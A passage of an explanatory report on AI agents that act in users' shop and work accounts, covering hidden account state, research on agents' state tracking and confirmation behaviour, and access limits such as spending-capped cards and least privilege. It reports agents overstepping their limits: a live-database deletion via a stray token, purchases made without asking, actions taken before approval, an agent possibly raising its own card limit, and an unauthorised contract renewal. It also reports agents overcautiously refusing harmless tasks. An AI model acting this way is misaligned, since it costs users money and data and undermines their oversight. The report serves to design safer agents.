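In the general formula, p is the chance of a charge, G is the gain if there is no charge, L is the loss if there is one, m is the share of charging accounts that the check misses, and c is the cost of checking.

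Value of checking first = (1 − p) × G − p × m × L − c

Checking is worthwhile when this value is higher than both $0, the value of not clicking, and (1 − p) × G − p × L, the value of clicking without checking. In the example, not clicking is better than clicking without checking, so the check that misses one account in ten is worthwhile if it costs less than $2.80.

A poor check can be worse than none. With these figures, a free check is worth $4 − $12 × m, where m is the share of charging accounts it misses, so it is worth nothing if it misses a third of them. An agent that clicks whenever it sees no one-click notice misses half of the charging accounts and loses $2 on average, so it would do better not to click at all. A check that wrongly flagged a quarter of the harmless accounts would also give up a quarter of the $4.

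The value of a perfect check depends on what the agent would do without it. Let p be the chance that a click triggers an immediate charge, G the gain from a harmless click, and L the loss from a charge. If the agent would otherwise not click, the check lets it click in the harmless accounts, which is worth (1 − p) × G. If it would otherwise click without checking, the check prevents the charges, which is worth p × L. The check's value is always the smaller of these two amounts. With G = $5 and L = $60, it is highest, at about $4.60, when the two amounts are equal, which happens at p = G / (G + L) = 5/65, or about 7.7%. If only one account in a thousand charged immediately, the check would be worth 6 cents, and the agent could reasonably click without it.

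The agent may not need to check the account's state if it can get what it needs through another action that is harmless in every state. In many shops, for example, it could press "Add to cart" and find the delivery price from there.

### Saved answers

An agent can save the answer to a check so that it doesn't have to repeat the check for every task, but the saved answer can go out of date. A note that one-click ordering is off stays correct until somebody changes the setting, but a note that the shop will ask for a password may be wrong as soon as somebody enters one.

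*StateWise* (Peng, Feng and colleagues, 2026) measured how a false record affects a coding agent. The agent kept records between tasks, such as whether a branch of a project was protected against forced changes. It did 150 tasks with correct records, then repeated them with one record made false and everything else the same. Unsafe actions rose from 0% of tasks to 42.7%, and the share of tasks the agent handled correctly fell from 80.7% to 38.7%. Deleting the record was much less dangerous than making it false, with unsafe actions in 9.3% of tasks.

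Telling an agent to look again helped only partly. In a related test, an agent told to inspect its surroundings and refresh what it knew did so in 105 of 150 tasks and still acted unsafely in 15.3%.

In the method that worked best, the software changed or removed one record at a time before an action with outside effects and had the model plan again each time. If the plan changed, the action depended on that record, so the software verified the record. It checked facts that a machine could observe with a read-only query, and asked the developer about anything that depended on the developer's wishes. It then saved the correction for later tasks. With this method, the agent handled 93.3% of the tasks correctly and took no unsafe actions.

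These results come from errors that the team planted one at a time, with simulated developers answering the questions. The team also supplied the queries that could verify each record, and a shopping site may not offer such queries.

### How well agents keep track of state

Shao and colleagues studied the software that takes screenshots for a model and performs its clicks. They confirmed 99 defects from problem reports about 40 open-source agent programs, then searched the other programs for the same mistakes, bringing the total to 335 failures. In 88 of them (26%), the model got a wrong, outdated or incomplete picture of the interface.

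Most of those 88 had little to do with hidden state. Many were clicks aimed at the wrong spot, or actions on things that didn't exist. About 14, estimated from the study's averages, were "state exposure gaps", where the software left out something that affected the next action. In one, an agent typed a WhatsApp message and clicked "Send", but its own transparent status window covered the button and received the click, so the message was never sent. In 119 of the 335 failures the program did the wrong thing without stopping, so an agent can't rely on an error message to reveal a mistake. These are counts of defects, not tasks, and don't show how often a user would encounter one.

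Agents also lose track of whose page they are on. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, collected more than 3,100 runs by GPT-5 and Claude models on long tasks. In one, a page loaded slowly behind a pop-up banner. The agent assumed it had reached the profile of "Mark Johnson", but the site was still showing "mike_chen", so its actions applied to him. The paper gives this as an illustration and doesn't count how often it happened. Reading the name again before acting could have prevented the mistake, even though a name on the page is the weakest kind of evidence.

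Agents often act before checking the facts they need. In *From Evidence to Action*, Lin, Cao and colleagues (2026) wrote 656 cases in areas such as customer service, finance and healthcare, and recorded what each agent had established before it acted. For example, an agent asked to refund a duplicate charge had to confirm that this charge was a duplicate and eligible for a refund, and looking up a different charge for the same amount didn't count.

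When models only had to judge whether a proposed action should go ahead, they were right in 78% to 98% of cases, depending on the model and the software around it. When they had to investigate and then take a single action, they succeeded in only 31% to 61%. Not all of these failures were harmful actions, because even a correct refund counts as a failure if the agent didn't check first. But an agent that acts correctly without checking in one account may be wrong in the next. Agents that did gather the evidence usually went on to act correctly.

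#### Seeing a fact and using it

Even an agent that opens the right page may ignore the information on it. *SEAM* (Zhou, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) presents 600 tasks in which each page is harmless by itself but the combination is dangerous. In one task, a colleague asks the agent to book a spa session for Mei Lin. One page shows that she is 22 weeks pregnant and should avoid water above 38 °C, and another shows that the session is in a hot tub at 40 °C.

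Agents opened the decisive page in at least 99.3% of runs, but general-purpose models from the DeepSeek, Qwen, GLM and Kimi families completed the harmful booking in 17.5% to 91.6% of runs. Models that reasoned before acting had the lower rates. One DeepSeek model had usually described the conflict in its reasoning before it confirmed the booking. When the user's instruction stated the danger in one sentence, the same group of models completed the booking in only 1.1% to 22.0% of runs.

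Claude and GPT models made the harmful booking in at most 3.6% of runs, but several avoided harm partly by completing fewer tasks. Three of the five configurations finished only 24% to 66% of the harmless versions. GPT-6.1-sol on a low reasoning setting did best overall. It made the harmful booking in 3.6% of runs and completed 84% of the harmless tasks.

Zhou and colleagues' tasks are about health and consent rather than payment settings. When they replaced the safety limits with budget limits, the facts on the screen affected the agents' actions somewhat less often. An agent could therefore read "1-Click is on" on a settings page and press the button anyway. A user who already knows about the setting should mention it in the task instead of leaving the agent to find it.

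General advice to be careful is less effective. *HERA* (Luo, Wen and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on 60 requests, each in one environment where it was possible and another where a change had made it impossible. With basic software around them, the models correctly gave up on 7% to 82% of the impossible requests. Adding an instruction about when to give up raised one model's rate from 62% to 68%, but its success on the possible requests fell from 68% to 63%. Better software, which included steps for weighing the evidence before deciding, raised the two rates to 83% and 77%.

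#### The same screen with different states behind it

No published experiment appears to have shown agents the same screen while varying only the account state behind it. The closest is *The GUI Is Not the State* (Liu, Jin and colleagues, 2026), which tested models that predict the next screen from the current screen and an action. Liu and colleagues made 800 pairs of situations in real Android apps. The screen and the action were identical within each pair, but a hidden difference, such as whether a file had been moved, led to different results.

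The models never got both halves of a pair right when given only the screen and the action, because identical inputs produce identical predictions. A larger model would fail in the same way. The models got both right in 5% to 16% of pairs when given the full history of earlier steps, and in 70% to 89% when the researchers supplied the hidden state itself.

So the models could mostly predict the result once they had the missing fact, but were poor at working out that fact from the history. The hidden facts in this experiment were files, clipboard contents, list orders and timers, and the history always contained enough to recover them. It often wouldn't contain enough to recover account state, such as whether a card is saved.

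Failure studies can also easily miss the problem. *Naive Visual Memory is Not Enough* (2026) found that the most common failure on a set of web tasks was choosing the wrong element on the page. But its AI judge labelled a failure only if the evidence was visible in the record of the run, and a setting that no page displayed would leave no such evidence.

### Asking the user

The agent can also ask the user, but this takes the user's time and the answer may be wrong. If answering takes 50 cents' worth of time, and the user wrongly approves one in ten clicks that would trigger a charge, asking is worth $2.80 − $0.50 = $2.30 in the "Buy now" example. That is better than clicking without checking or giving up, but a quick look at the settings page may cost less.

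#### What the question has to name

"Shall I continue?" is a poor question because the user can't see what they would be approving. A useful one would read: "Charge $60 to the Visa ending 4242 in your personal account? This is the live shop, and the order goes through at once." It names four things that the user may be wrong about:

- the account, in case the agent is in the work account;
- the card, in case the default has changed;
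- the full amount, including any fees;
- the system, in case the user thinks this is a test.

*HINTBench* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) is a collection of unsafe agent runs in which nobody attacked the agent. It treats a money transfer as a violation if the agent submits it without confirming the recipient's account and the amount, even if the user asked for the transfer. Leaving such mistakes to a later review is risky. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 80 out of 100 at telling unsafe runs from safe ones, but 36 at finding the unsafe step and its exact type.

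To ask the user a good question, the agent needs to know the account's state already. If it doesn't know whether "Buy now" charges the user immediately, it should say so, and not describe the click as a way to see the delivery price.

An agent that can't see whether one-click ordering is on may also not ask before it makes a payment. According to OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*, the company's current agent asks for confirmation before actions that are hard to undo or create a commitment, such as making a payment. Such a rule works only if the agent recognises the action, and an agent that expects "Buy now" to open a review page has no reason to think that clicking it will make a payment.

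#### What users don't know

Users are often wrong about their own settings. Crane didn't know what the PocketOS token could do, and Lemkin's team assumed that their app's preview had its own database. If an agent had asked whether the live data was safe, either would probably have confidently said yes.

An agent should look up facts in the system and ask the user what they want, as Peng and colleagues' method does. The agent can find the default card in the shop's account settings, but only the user knows whether they want the item. When the agent can't look up a fact, it can ask the user to open the settings page and read it out, which is safer than asking them to answer from memory.

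#### How reliably agents ask

OpenAI's January 2025 system card for Operator, a report on the product's risks, describes a test of 607 tasks covering 20 kinds of risky action, including purchases and emails. The agent asked for confirmation in 92% of them on average, so about one risky action in twelve would have gone ahead without a question. The agent bought Fowler's eggs about two weeks after the report came out. OpenAI's help page for the current product describes when the agent should ask, but doesn't give a success rate.

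Users have reported similar lapses. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) analysed 221 Reddit posts and interviewed 14 users for *Characterizing Unintended Consequences in Human-GUI Agent Collaboration for Web Browsing*. One post described an agent that ordered two items without notifying the user.

An agent that asks the user for approval may go ahead without waiting for the answer. *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (2026) tested two personal agents, each with two models, on proposals that the user had accepted and proposals that the user hadn't acknowledged. The agents carried out the accepted proposals at most 17 percentage points more often than the unacknowledged ones. In one of the four combinations, they acted slightly more often when the user hadn't responded. So for a purchase, the software should block the click until the user says yes.

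A refusal can also leave the agent stuck. When Peng and colleagues' agent had a false record and needed approval for each action, it did nothing unsafe, but it handled only 36% of tasks correctly. The simulated developer could stop a wrong action, but the agent couldn't tell from a refusal which of its records was false.

A user who asks the agent about its progress partway through a task may also get a wrong answer. *The Unreliable Progress Bar* (2026) had agents report their progress during telecom customer-service tasks. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.5 were right at least 90% of the time before they had acted and at least 87% of the time after they had finished, but no more than 12% of the time in between. The shop's order page is a better place to check whether an order has gone through.

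#### How frequent questions wear people down

Each question takes some of the user's attention, and people give later questions less of it. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners described clicking through familiar permission requests and sometimes skipping the review when they were short of time. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) found a similar pattern among people who review code written by AI agents. Over time, approval rates rose by 9.1 percentage points among 241 reviewers of code from GitHub's Copilot, and by 3.8 points among 95 reviewers of code from another agent, Devin. The agents' code might have improved, but reviewers also put less effort into their comments, which the study takes as a sign of habit more than of earned trust. But 35% of the reviewers whose rate changed by at least five points approved less often.

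In the "Buy now" example, asking is worthwhile only if the user is attentive. If tired users wrongly approve a third of the charging clicks instead of a tenth, asking has no benefit and wastes 50 cents of their time. An agent that asks about every harmless click could therefore tire users until its important questions are useless.

Many users eventually stop the agent from asking for approval. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that the user's review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking, often to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the files. Some of Zhang and colleagues' interviewees found waiting and confirming so slow that they might as well have done the task themselves.

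Shops can't easily solve this by adding confirmation pages. *Affora* (2026) tested common design advice on agents that use computers and found that extra confirmations made the agents' tasks longer. It didn't measure whether the confirmations prevented harm.

The calculation suggests that an agent should ask the user only before clicks where a charge or deletion is fairly likely, the loss would be large, and the agent can't look up the answer itself. The agent doesn't need to ask about "Buy now" if one-click ordering is plainly off, but it is worth interrupting the user if the agent has found no settings page and the item costs $60.

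## Ways to limit what an agent's account can do

An agent can check a shop's settings before clicking to find out which state the account is in, or its operator can give it an account where the dangerous states can't occur. In the expected-loss formula, Σ P(s) × L(a, s), a check improves the agent's estimate of the probabilities, while a restriction changes the actual probabilities or losses. Signing the agent out of a shop reduces the probability of a charge to the card stored there to zero. A $50 card limit caps the loss from a mistaken order but doesn't make the mistake less likely.

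### Starting with an empty session

An agent in a browser with no cookies isn't signed in to any site, so it doesn't have to work out who is signed in, which card is the default or whether somebody has just typed a password. OpenAI offered a logged-out mode in Atlas, a browser with a built-in agent. According to OpenAI's *Using Ask ChatGPT sidebar and ChatGPT Agent on Atlas*, an agent in this mode ignored the browser's existing cookies and had no access to the user's accounts without specific approval. In logged-in mode, it could use any site where the user was already signed in, though it paused on some sensitive sites, such as banks, to make sure the user was watching.

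OpenAI recommended logged-out mode to protect against attackers, but it also limits ordinary mistakes. A signed-out agent that presses "Buy now" by mistake usually reaches a sign-in page or a card form, though it could still send a message through a public contact form. Approval to sign in covers the whole account, including any card stored there.

OpenAI has discontinued Atlas and moved its work to other products. *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work* gave August 9, 2026 as Atlas's last day. One current product is ChatGPT's cloud browser, which runs on a remote computer. In July 2026, it was stricter than Atlas's logged-out mode had been. OpenAI limited it to public pages, where it couldn't sign in, use autofill or pay, and the task stopped if a site required any of these. An operator could therefore be sure that the agent wasn't using a signed-in account or a saved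 card.

That changed on August 25, according to Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT signs in to your accounts now and stays signed in*. When the agent reaches a login page, it stops. A second model checks the page for signs of phishing, and then the user types the password into a form that the agent's model can't read. The session stays in the cloud browser for later tasks until it expires. Notebookcheck notes that this browser is on a machine that keeps running when the user's laptop is off.

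The cloud browser still doesn't load cookies, saved passwords or sign-ins from the user's own browser, so it starts with access to fewer accounts than an agent working in that browser. But its access grows as the user signs it in to more sites. Someone who signs it in to a grocery shop in September and an airline in October may have an agent that can reach both in November. The user can sign it out by clearing the data for one site or all sites in the settings. That may not end all of the agent's access to an account, because ChatGPT can also work through connected apps, which presumably don't depend on the browser's cookies.

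OpenAI now has separate rules for opening a site and for taking an important action there. For opening sites, the user chooses a general setting:

- **Always ask:** the user reviews every request to open a new site. By default, ChatGPT asks in this way.
- **Auto approve:** ChatGPT reviews the address and asks only if it seems unsafe.
- **Always allow:** the agent can open any site. OpenAI advises against this.

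The user can also allow or block individual sites, which overrides the general setting. Even on an allowed site, the agent should ask in the chat before making a booking or payment. But an agent may fail to ask, as Operator sometimes did in OpenAI's 2025 test, so it is safer to block shops that the task doesn't need.

Other agents work in a browser on the user's own machine. In *Claude Code Complete User Handbook*, a guide to Anthropic's coding agent, Soldani (2026) notes that the agent can use the browser's signed-in sessions and recommends a dedicated browser profile, which keeps its own cookies. But a profile separates only what the browser holds. Soldani also warns that scheduled routines run with every connected credential, so a routine could still reach an account through a connector even if the browser profile isn't signed in to it.

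### Keeping passwords and saved cards from the agent

An agent can also gain access partway through a task if the browser fills in a password or card for it. In *Introducing ChatGPT Atlas*, Willison quotes launch rules that barred Atlas's agent from using saved passwords or autofill data. Such rules would have stopped Comet's autofill from giving a card to Guardio's fake Walmart shop, but not Fowler's egg order, because that card was saved in the Instacart account. Willison still found the risks of such browsers "insurmountably high", partly because the main defence seemed to be for the user to watch everything the agent did.

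An unlocked password manager is also hidden state. A login page that would stop an agent on one computer may offer a saved login on another, and a click or two then signs the agent in. 1Password, a company that sells a password manager, describes how its integration with Anthropic's Claude prevents this. While the agent controls a tab, the software removes its own suggestions, save prompts and notifications from that tab. The agent can sign in only by this route:

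1. It asks for access to a site and may give a reason.
2. The 1Password app shows the user the request and the matching logins, and the user approves or refuses.
3. The software fills in the login, but only on a page that matches the website saved with it, and submits the form. The agent stops reading the page in the meantime.
4. If the submission fails, the software clears the form before the agent continues.

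Each approval covers one agent session, and the browser extension deletes its copy of the login when the task ends, or after nine hours at most. This is the vendor's own description, with no test results. The vendor acknowledges the main gap, which is that once the agent has signed in, only its own safeguards control what it does on the site. The nine-hour limit doesn't close this gap because it applies to the password, and the site's cookie may last for weeks.

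### Limiting which sites the agent can use

When a task needs a browser with several signed-in accounts, the operator can restrict which of them the agent can reach. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes Google's design for doing this. For each task, Chrome keeps two lists of origins (an origin is roughly one site's address). The agent may read pages from origins on the first list, and may read, click and type on pages from origins on the second. When the agent tries to add an origin, a separate check that never reads web content decides whether the task needs it.

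Suppose a user wants the ingredients for a recipe delivered. The recipe site goes on the read-only list, the grocery shop goes on the list where the agent can click, and the user's bank goes on neither. The agent can't use the bank's site, so it doesn't matter whether the user is signed in there. But the agent can press any button on the grocery shop's site, and one-click ordering is as hard to notice as before.

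Google's first version tracked only the sites where the agent could both read and act. Google planned to add the read-only list later.

Chrome also asks the user for confirmation before the agent opens a site on a fixed list of sensitive ones, such as banking and medical sites, and before it signs in with a saved password. Before a purchase, a payment or a message, the agent "will try to pause" for permission or hand the last step to the user.

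The list of sensitive sites works whatever state the account is in, because the software only has to compare addresses. The purchase rule is less reliable, because the agent has to recognise that a click will buy something. If a user is already signed in to an ordinary shop with one-click ordering, only the purchase rule could trigger a prompt.

Another model in Chrome, the User Alignment Critic, can block an action that doesn't serve the user's goal. Google gives it only a summary of the proposed action, so that text on a malicious page can't influence it. It could stop an agent from buying shoes when the user asked for a recipe, but it probably has even less information than the agent about what "Buy now" does in the user's account. Parker gives no success rates for the critic or the confirmations.

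### Limiting what the agent can spend

Deleting the saved card from a shop's account brings back the card form at checkout, and turning off one-click ordering brings back the review page. Both are free, but the owner has to do them at every shop the agent might use, and also remove cards saved in the browser and in digital wallets. These changes also slow down the owner's own shopping, so the owner may later save the card again and forget that the agent can use it.

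#### Cards with a limit

A card with a spending limit works even when the agent misjudges the shop's settings, because the card company applies the limit after the agent places the order. *Privacy Cards*, a vendor's product page, describes cards that work only once, only at one merchant or only in one category of shop. Customers can set a weekly or monthly limit on a category card, and the company declines charges above it. A limit would have stopped Fowler's $31.43 egg order only if it had been set below that amount.

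An agent can stay within its limits and still make a purchase that nobody wanted. OpenAI's guide *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) describes an invoice-processing agent that notices a document-signing subscription is about to lapse and tries to renew it so that its work can continue. The vendor and the amount may both be within its limits, but nobody authorised it to commit the company to a contract.

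The limited card also has to be the only one the agent can use. If the owner's ordinary card is still the default in the shop account, the agent may pay with that.

An operator should also check who can change the spending limit. Anthropic's *Privacy.com* lists the tools in a connector that lets Claude manage virtual cards, including tools to create a card, unpause one and change its spending limit. An agent with those tools might respond to a declined payment by raising its own limit to finish the task. The person who sets the limit should not give those tools to the agent that makes the purchases.

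A single-use card only partly protects the user from subscription charges. If a free trial turns into a $15-a-month subscription, the company could charge the card at most once. But a declined payment doesn't cancel the subscription, and the company may still ask for the money.

#### A new card for each purchase

Some wallets create a card for one approved purchase. Stripe's *Enable agents to spend* describes a version for customers in the United States and Canada. The agent submits the amount, the seller and an explanation of at least 100 characters. The customer has 30 minutes to approve, and the agent then receives a card number that works once. If the price turns out higher, the customer has to approve the new total. The wallet also has limits per transaction, per day and per 30 days.

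A card limited to the amount the customer approved helps with shops that don't show the full price until late in the checkout. Some need card details before they show delivery or tax, so the agent may have to request approval before it knows the total. With an ordinary stored card, it could pay whatever the final page showed. But the agent also writes the explanation that the customer reads before approving, so if it has misunderstood the task, the customer may approve a clear and confident description of the wrong item.

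The same wallet has a test mode, which the agent must specify. If the agent leaves out that instruction during an intended test, it creates a real request. The customer would still have to approve the request before any money moved, and could notice the mistake then.

On November 13, 2026, OpenAI announced a similar product in *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026). According to Pogorelec's *ChatGPT Wallet lets agents pay without seeing your card number* (2026), the user reviews the items, the total and the card, then approves with a fingerprint, Face ID or a similar check. The card network issues a substitute card number for the purchase only after the user approves. In Fowler's case the agent paid without asking, but an agent that relies on this wallet has no number to pay with until it gets approval. The fingerprint proves that the user was present, but they could still approve without reading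 the total.

For now the wallet is available only to adults in the United States who subscribe to ChatGPT Pro and hold an eligible card. Pogorelec adds that shops' fraud filters may reject purchases the user has approved.

Neither wallet protects a card already saved with a shop. If an agent signs in to a shop with one-click ordering and presses "Buy now", the shop charges the saved card without requiring the wallet's approval. Anyone who uses one of these wallets should therefore also delete their saved cards from shop accounts.

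Stripe and OpenAI both expect to relax the approvals. Hill writes in *Giving agents the ability to pay* that Stripe plans to let people choose when an agent can spend without asking again. Steele (2026) reports in *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases* that OpenAI wants agents to have more control eventually. Such a setting would add to the account's state, so the same click could lead to an approval screen for one user and a payment for another.

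Companies can give each agent its own card. Stripe's *Issuing for agents* lets them limit each agent's spending and restrict the types of merchant where a card works. Separate cards also show which agent spent the money, unlike a card shared by a whole department.

### Narrower roles and separate test credentials

In a work account, the operator can limit the damage an agent can do by giving it a restricted role. If the role is read-only, the server refuses deletions even when the agent mistakes the live system for the test system. This follows the principle of least privilege, which means giving a program only the access its task needs.

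*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) gives an example from GitHub, which hosts software projects. With an older, broad type of token, a coding assistant can use about 40 tools, 16 of which can change things, in every project the user can access. To summarise the open issues in one project, it needs only two read-only tools. A newer type of token can limit it to reading that project. But if the user then asks it to fix a failing build, it needs write permission, so somebody has to issue another token.

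Broad access is riskier because agents often choose a more powerful tool than the job requires. Parkinson and colleagues cite a test of 11 agents in 544 scenarios, in which six agents did this more than 30% of the time.

Separate credentials for test and live systems protect against an agent confusing the two. If the agent's credentials work only in the test system, a command sent to the live one returns an error. This protection fails if the agent can find a live credential, like the token that the agent at PocketOS found in an unrelated file. The service can still limit the damage with checks and delays, such as Hossen's list of authorised actions or the 48-hour wait that Railway added to deletions.

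Time limits help with access the agent needs only briefly. OpenAI's guide for companies recommends short-lived credentials for a single task and temporary grants instead of permanent ones. It also warns that ending a task doesn't necessarily cancel its access, because a token the agent has already passed to another service may keep working. The operator has to revoke the token separately.

### Meta's Rule of Two

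Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) limits the combination of powers an agent has. Until developers can reliably detect malicious instructions, it allows an agent no more than two of these properties in one session:

- **A:** it processes input that may be untrustworthy, such as web pages.
- **B:** it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it can change things or communicate with the outside world.

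An agent that reads untrusted content, has access to private data and can take actions such as submitting forms or making bookings must have supervision, for instance a person who approves its actions. In one of Meta's examples, a research assistant reads the open web and fills in forms, so it runs in a browser without preloaded session data. In another, a travel assistant reads the web and has the user's private information, so a person confirms each reservation or deposit.

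Meta designed the rule to protect against attacks and warns that it isn't enough to prevent an agent's own mistakes or deal with excessive privileges. How much it helps with mistakes depends on which property the operator removes. An agent without B has no signed-in account to misuse, and an agent without C can't buy or delete anything. Removing A gives much less protection. The internal coding agent in Meta's example reads only trusted material, has access to some live systems and can change them with little human review. It satisfies the rule but could still delete a live database it mistook for a test copy.

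### Access that expires and costs something

Parkinson and colleagues proposed "elastic least privilege" in October 2026 as an alternative to choosing between broad access and constant approval requests. The agent starts with a small amount of access and can temporarily get more, up to a maximum the account's owner sets. Each temporary increase uses part of a budget that refills over time, and the agent can see how much each option would use before choosing. Some actions and combinations are forbidden no matter how much of the budget is left.

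The price per minute of the borrowed access is:

Price = s × Σ (h × w), summed over everything the agent has borrowed

Here w is the power of the access, which is 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for changing settings or permissions. The factor h starts at 1 and rises if the agent keeps making requests. The multiplier s rises as the agent gets closer to a forbidden combination. For example, if the forbidden combination is access to all of Meta's properties, s is 1.5 for an agent with access to one of them and 3 for an agent with access to two, and the system refuses access to the last one.

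Take an agent that has read public comments, which count as untrustworthy input, and now has to fix a public project. Reading the code costs 1.5 × 1 = 1.5 units a minute. Reading and writing costs 3 × (1 + 3) = 12, because writing to a public project also gives the agent property C. The agent could read for six minutes to find the fault and then borrow write access for six more, by which time the repeated request has raised the price to 14:

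6 × 1.5 + 6 × 14 = 93 units

Borrowing both read and write access from the start for 20 minutes would use 20 × 12 = 240 units and leave the agent with write access for more than three times as long. An agent conserving its budget therefore has a reason to look before it changes anything.

These figures come from a short simulation that Parkinson and colleagues built to illustrate the idea. Nobody has shown that agents would take the prices into account, and this is the paper's central open question.

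Expiry limits how long an agent has access, but the agent can do harm well before its access ends. The deletion at PocketOS took nine seconds, far less than the 20 minutes of write access that the example allows. Parkinson and colleagues recommend forbidding irreversible actions or requiring approval for each one.

The proposal relies on one system to grant and withdraw all of the agent's access. This is also hard to arrange for browser agents, because a shop's cookie usually gives access to the whole account, with no separate permission for reading prices. GitHub can already issue tokens that expire after an hour and cover only named projects, but a shop would have to build something similar before it could give an agent only the access it needs.

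### Two example configurations

Suppose a household wants one agent to compare grocery prices at three shops and another to repeat a grocery order of about $80 every week. The limits below are invented examples that the household would adjust to its own spending.

| | Comparing prices | Reordering a fixed list |
|---|---|---|
| Session | An empty browser profile, not signed in anywhere | A separate profile, signed in to one shop |
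| Account | None | A new account used only by the agent |
| Sites | The three shops | That shop |
| Passwords and autofill | Off | Off, and a person signs in when the session expires |
| Payment | No card | One card that works only at that shop, with a limit of $95 a week |
| One-click ordering | Doesn't matter | Off |
| Confirmation | Before sending any form with personal details | If the basket differs from the list or costs more than $90 |

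The price comparison agent needs a postcode to get delivery prices, but it doesn't need an account. It can fill a basket and go through checkout as far as the shop allows a guest to. If it presses "Buy now" by mistake, it has nothing to pay with. Its errors will mostly be wrong prices, because a guest may not see members' discounts. If the household wants those discounts, it can create an account at each shop without saving a card. The agent could then change the account's details but still couldn't buy anything.

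Reordering is riskier because the agent has to be able to spend money. The new account has no old cards, gift balances or forgotten subscriptions, so the household knows what is in it from the start. Turning off one-click ordering makes the shop show the basket before the order goes through. A simple program, separate from the model, can then compare the items and quantities with the list and block the order if they differ. This is more reliable than asking the model to check its own work, though the program can check only what the shop displays.

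The weekly limit mainly protects against duplicate orders. After an $80 order, only $15 of the $95 limit remains, so the card company would decline a second $80 order in the same week. A monthly limit of $380 allows about the same spending over time but would allow four $80 orders in one day. Because the weekly limit is close to the usual total, a week of high prices could push the order above $95 and leave the household without groceries until somebody raised the limit.

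Instead of a fixed limit, the household could use a single-purchase card and approve every order. That would take one approval a week, few enough that somebody might read each request. With the fixed limit, the agent could place an order of $90 or less that matches the list without a response from anyone, even when the household is away and nobody wants the food.

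## Whether operators should limit account access

An agent with no account can't waste money in one, but it can't reorder the groceries either. The argument for deliberate limits has four premises:

1. Agents cannot reliably tell which state an account is in.
2. In some states, a mistake is expensive.
3. Removing such a state in advance works better than trying to detect it.
4. The usefulness that the operator loses is worth less than the harm avoided.

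An operator has to test these premises separately for each limit. Turning off one-click ordering adds a click or two to each order, while signing the agent out of every site prevents it from doing most errands. The fourth premise is therefore easy to accept for turning off one-click ordering and much harder for a complete sign-out.

### Better agents

More capable agents may check account state well enough to make limits unnecessary. In Hossen's test with two similarly named workspaces, GPT-5.5 avoided the mistake that a smaller model made every time. If an agent sees on the settings page that one-click ordering is on and acts accordingly, no one needs to turn the setting off.

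But skill helps only with facts the agent can look up. If a shop doesn't show how long it will wait before asking for the password again, a more skilled agent can't find out either. People also give more work to agents that do it well. If agents make a tenth as many mistakes per task but people give them twenty times as many tasks, the total number of mistakes doubles.

The case for some limits weakens as agents get better at reading accounts. In a shop with a clear settings page, an operator could reasonably leave one-click ordering on once the agent has shown, over many orders, that it checks the page and uses what it finds. But however well an agent reads the account, the operator has no reason to give it powers its tasks never use, such as access to a stored card when it only compares prices.

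### Small losses and personal choice

Many mistakes cost little, and the person who pays for them may not mind. Fowler's eggs, for example, cost $31.43. Someone who saves an hour a week by letting an agent shop could lose that much every few months and still value the time saved more than the money lost.

A few large losses can still outweigh many small ones. Suppose 99 mistaken orders cost $30 each and one costs $3,000. The single large order accounts for about half of the $5,970 total. A card that declines any order above $100 would block it without requiring the owner to approve the others. A spending limit can therefore be worthwhile even when most mistakes are too cheap to justify having the owner approve every purchase.

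There is also an argument from principle that adults may delegate their own money and accounts as they like. People already give credit cards to human assistants. When Amazon objected to the shopping agent in Perplexity's Comet browser, Perplexity made this argument, complaining that Amazon did not believe "in your right to hire labor" (SiliconANGLE, 2025).

This is a strong objection to forcing limits on an informed adult who risks only their own money, but not to a cautious default that the adult can change. Many people also don't know what they are delegating, as Fowler and Crane found out, and accounts often hold things that belong to other people. The drivers who arrived to collect their cars after PocketOS lost its database had not agreed to give an agent access to their bookings.

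### False assurance

A limit can also make an operator feel safer than they are. At PocketOS, keeping the agent in staging didn't help once it found a token in an unrelated file. A household that removes the card from a shop account may forget the one saved in the browser.

Limiting an agent's account access can increase losses if the operator then stops watching the agent. Suppose an unwatched agent's mistakes would cost $100 a month, and the operator's supervision prevents 60% of that, leaving a loss of $40. The operator then adds a limit that prevents half of the original $100 loss, trusts it and stops watching. The monthly loss rises to $50. A limit that replaces supervision reduces losses only if it prevents more than the supervision did.

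Operators can deal with much of this by testing the limits they set. They can tell the agent to buy a cheap item or delete a worthless record and see whether the server refuses. If the action goes through, they have found the gap with little harm done. One test can't find every route around the limits, so a team with valuable data would still need to search for stray credentials and keep backups where the agent can't reach them.

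The third premise holds only for limits that remove a dangerous state, such as a server refusing deletions or a card company declining large charges. An instruction not to use the stored card leaves the card working, so the operator still depends on the agent to recognise a purchase.

### What limits cost

Many errands need an account, but few need everything in it:

| Errand | What the agent needs | What the operator can still remove |
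|---|---|---|
| Reopening a saved cart | Sign-in | Stored cards |
| Comparing member prices | Sign-in | Stored cards |
| Repeating an order | Sign-in and a way to pay | One-click ordering and cards without a limit |
| Collecting invoices | Sign-in | Stored cards, and in a work account the right to change records |

An agent can still do harm with the access that remains. Most shops have no read-only sign-in, so an agent that collects invoices could change the delivery address. Some accounts need a stored card to keep a subscription running, and the user would lose the service if the card were removed.

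Limits that require repeated effort have a further cost. OpenAI's move to persistent sign-in for its cloud browser suggests that users didn't want to enter a password for every task. Somebody who tires of doing so may give the agent their main browser profile, with every account in it. Suppose ordinary access to one shop has an expected loss of $4 a month, limited access has one of $1, and the main profile has one of $10. If a share f of users abandon the limit for the main profile, the average loss matches ordinary access when:

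(1 − f) × $1 + f × $10 = $4, so f = 1/3

With these invented figures, the limit does more harm than good if over a third of users abandon it. Nobody seems to have measured the real share.

This objection is a reason to prefer limits that people set once, such as a card limit or a restricted role, over those that interrupt every task, but it doesn't rule out all interruptions. The judge in the Amazon case on children's purchases observed that a shop can make buying smooth and still ask for consent. An operator could let the agent stay signed in to a grocery account with no saved card and ask the user only to approve the payment.

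### Households, employers and software teams

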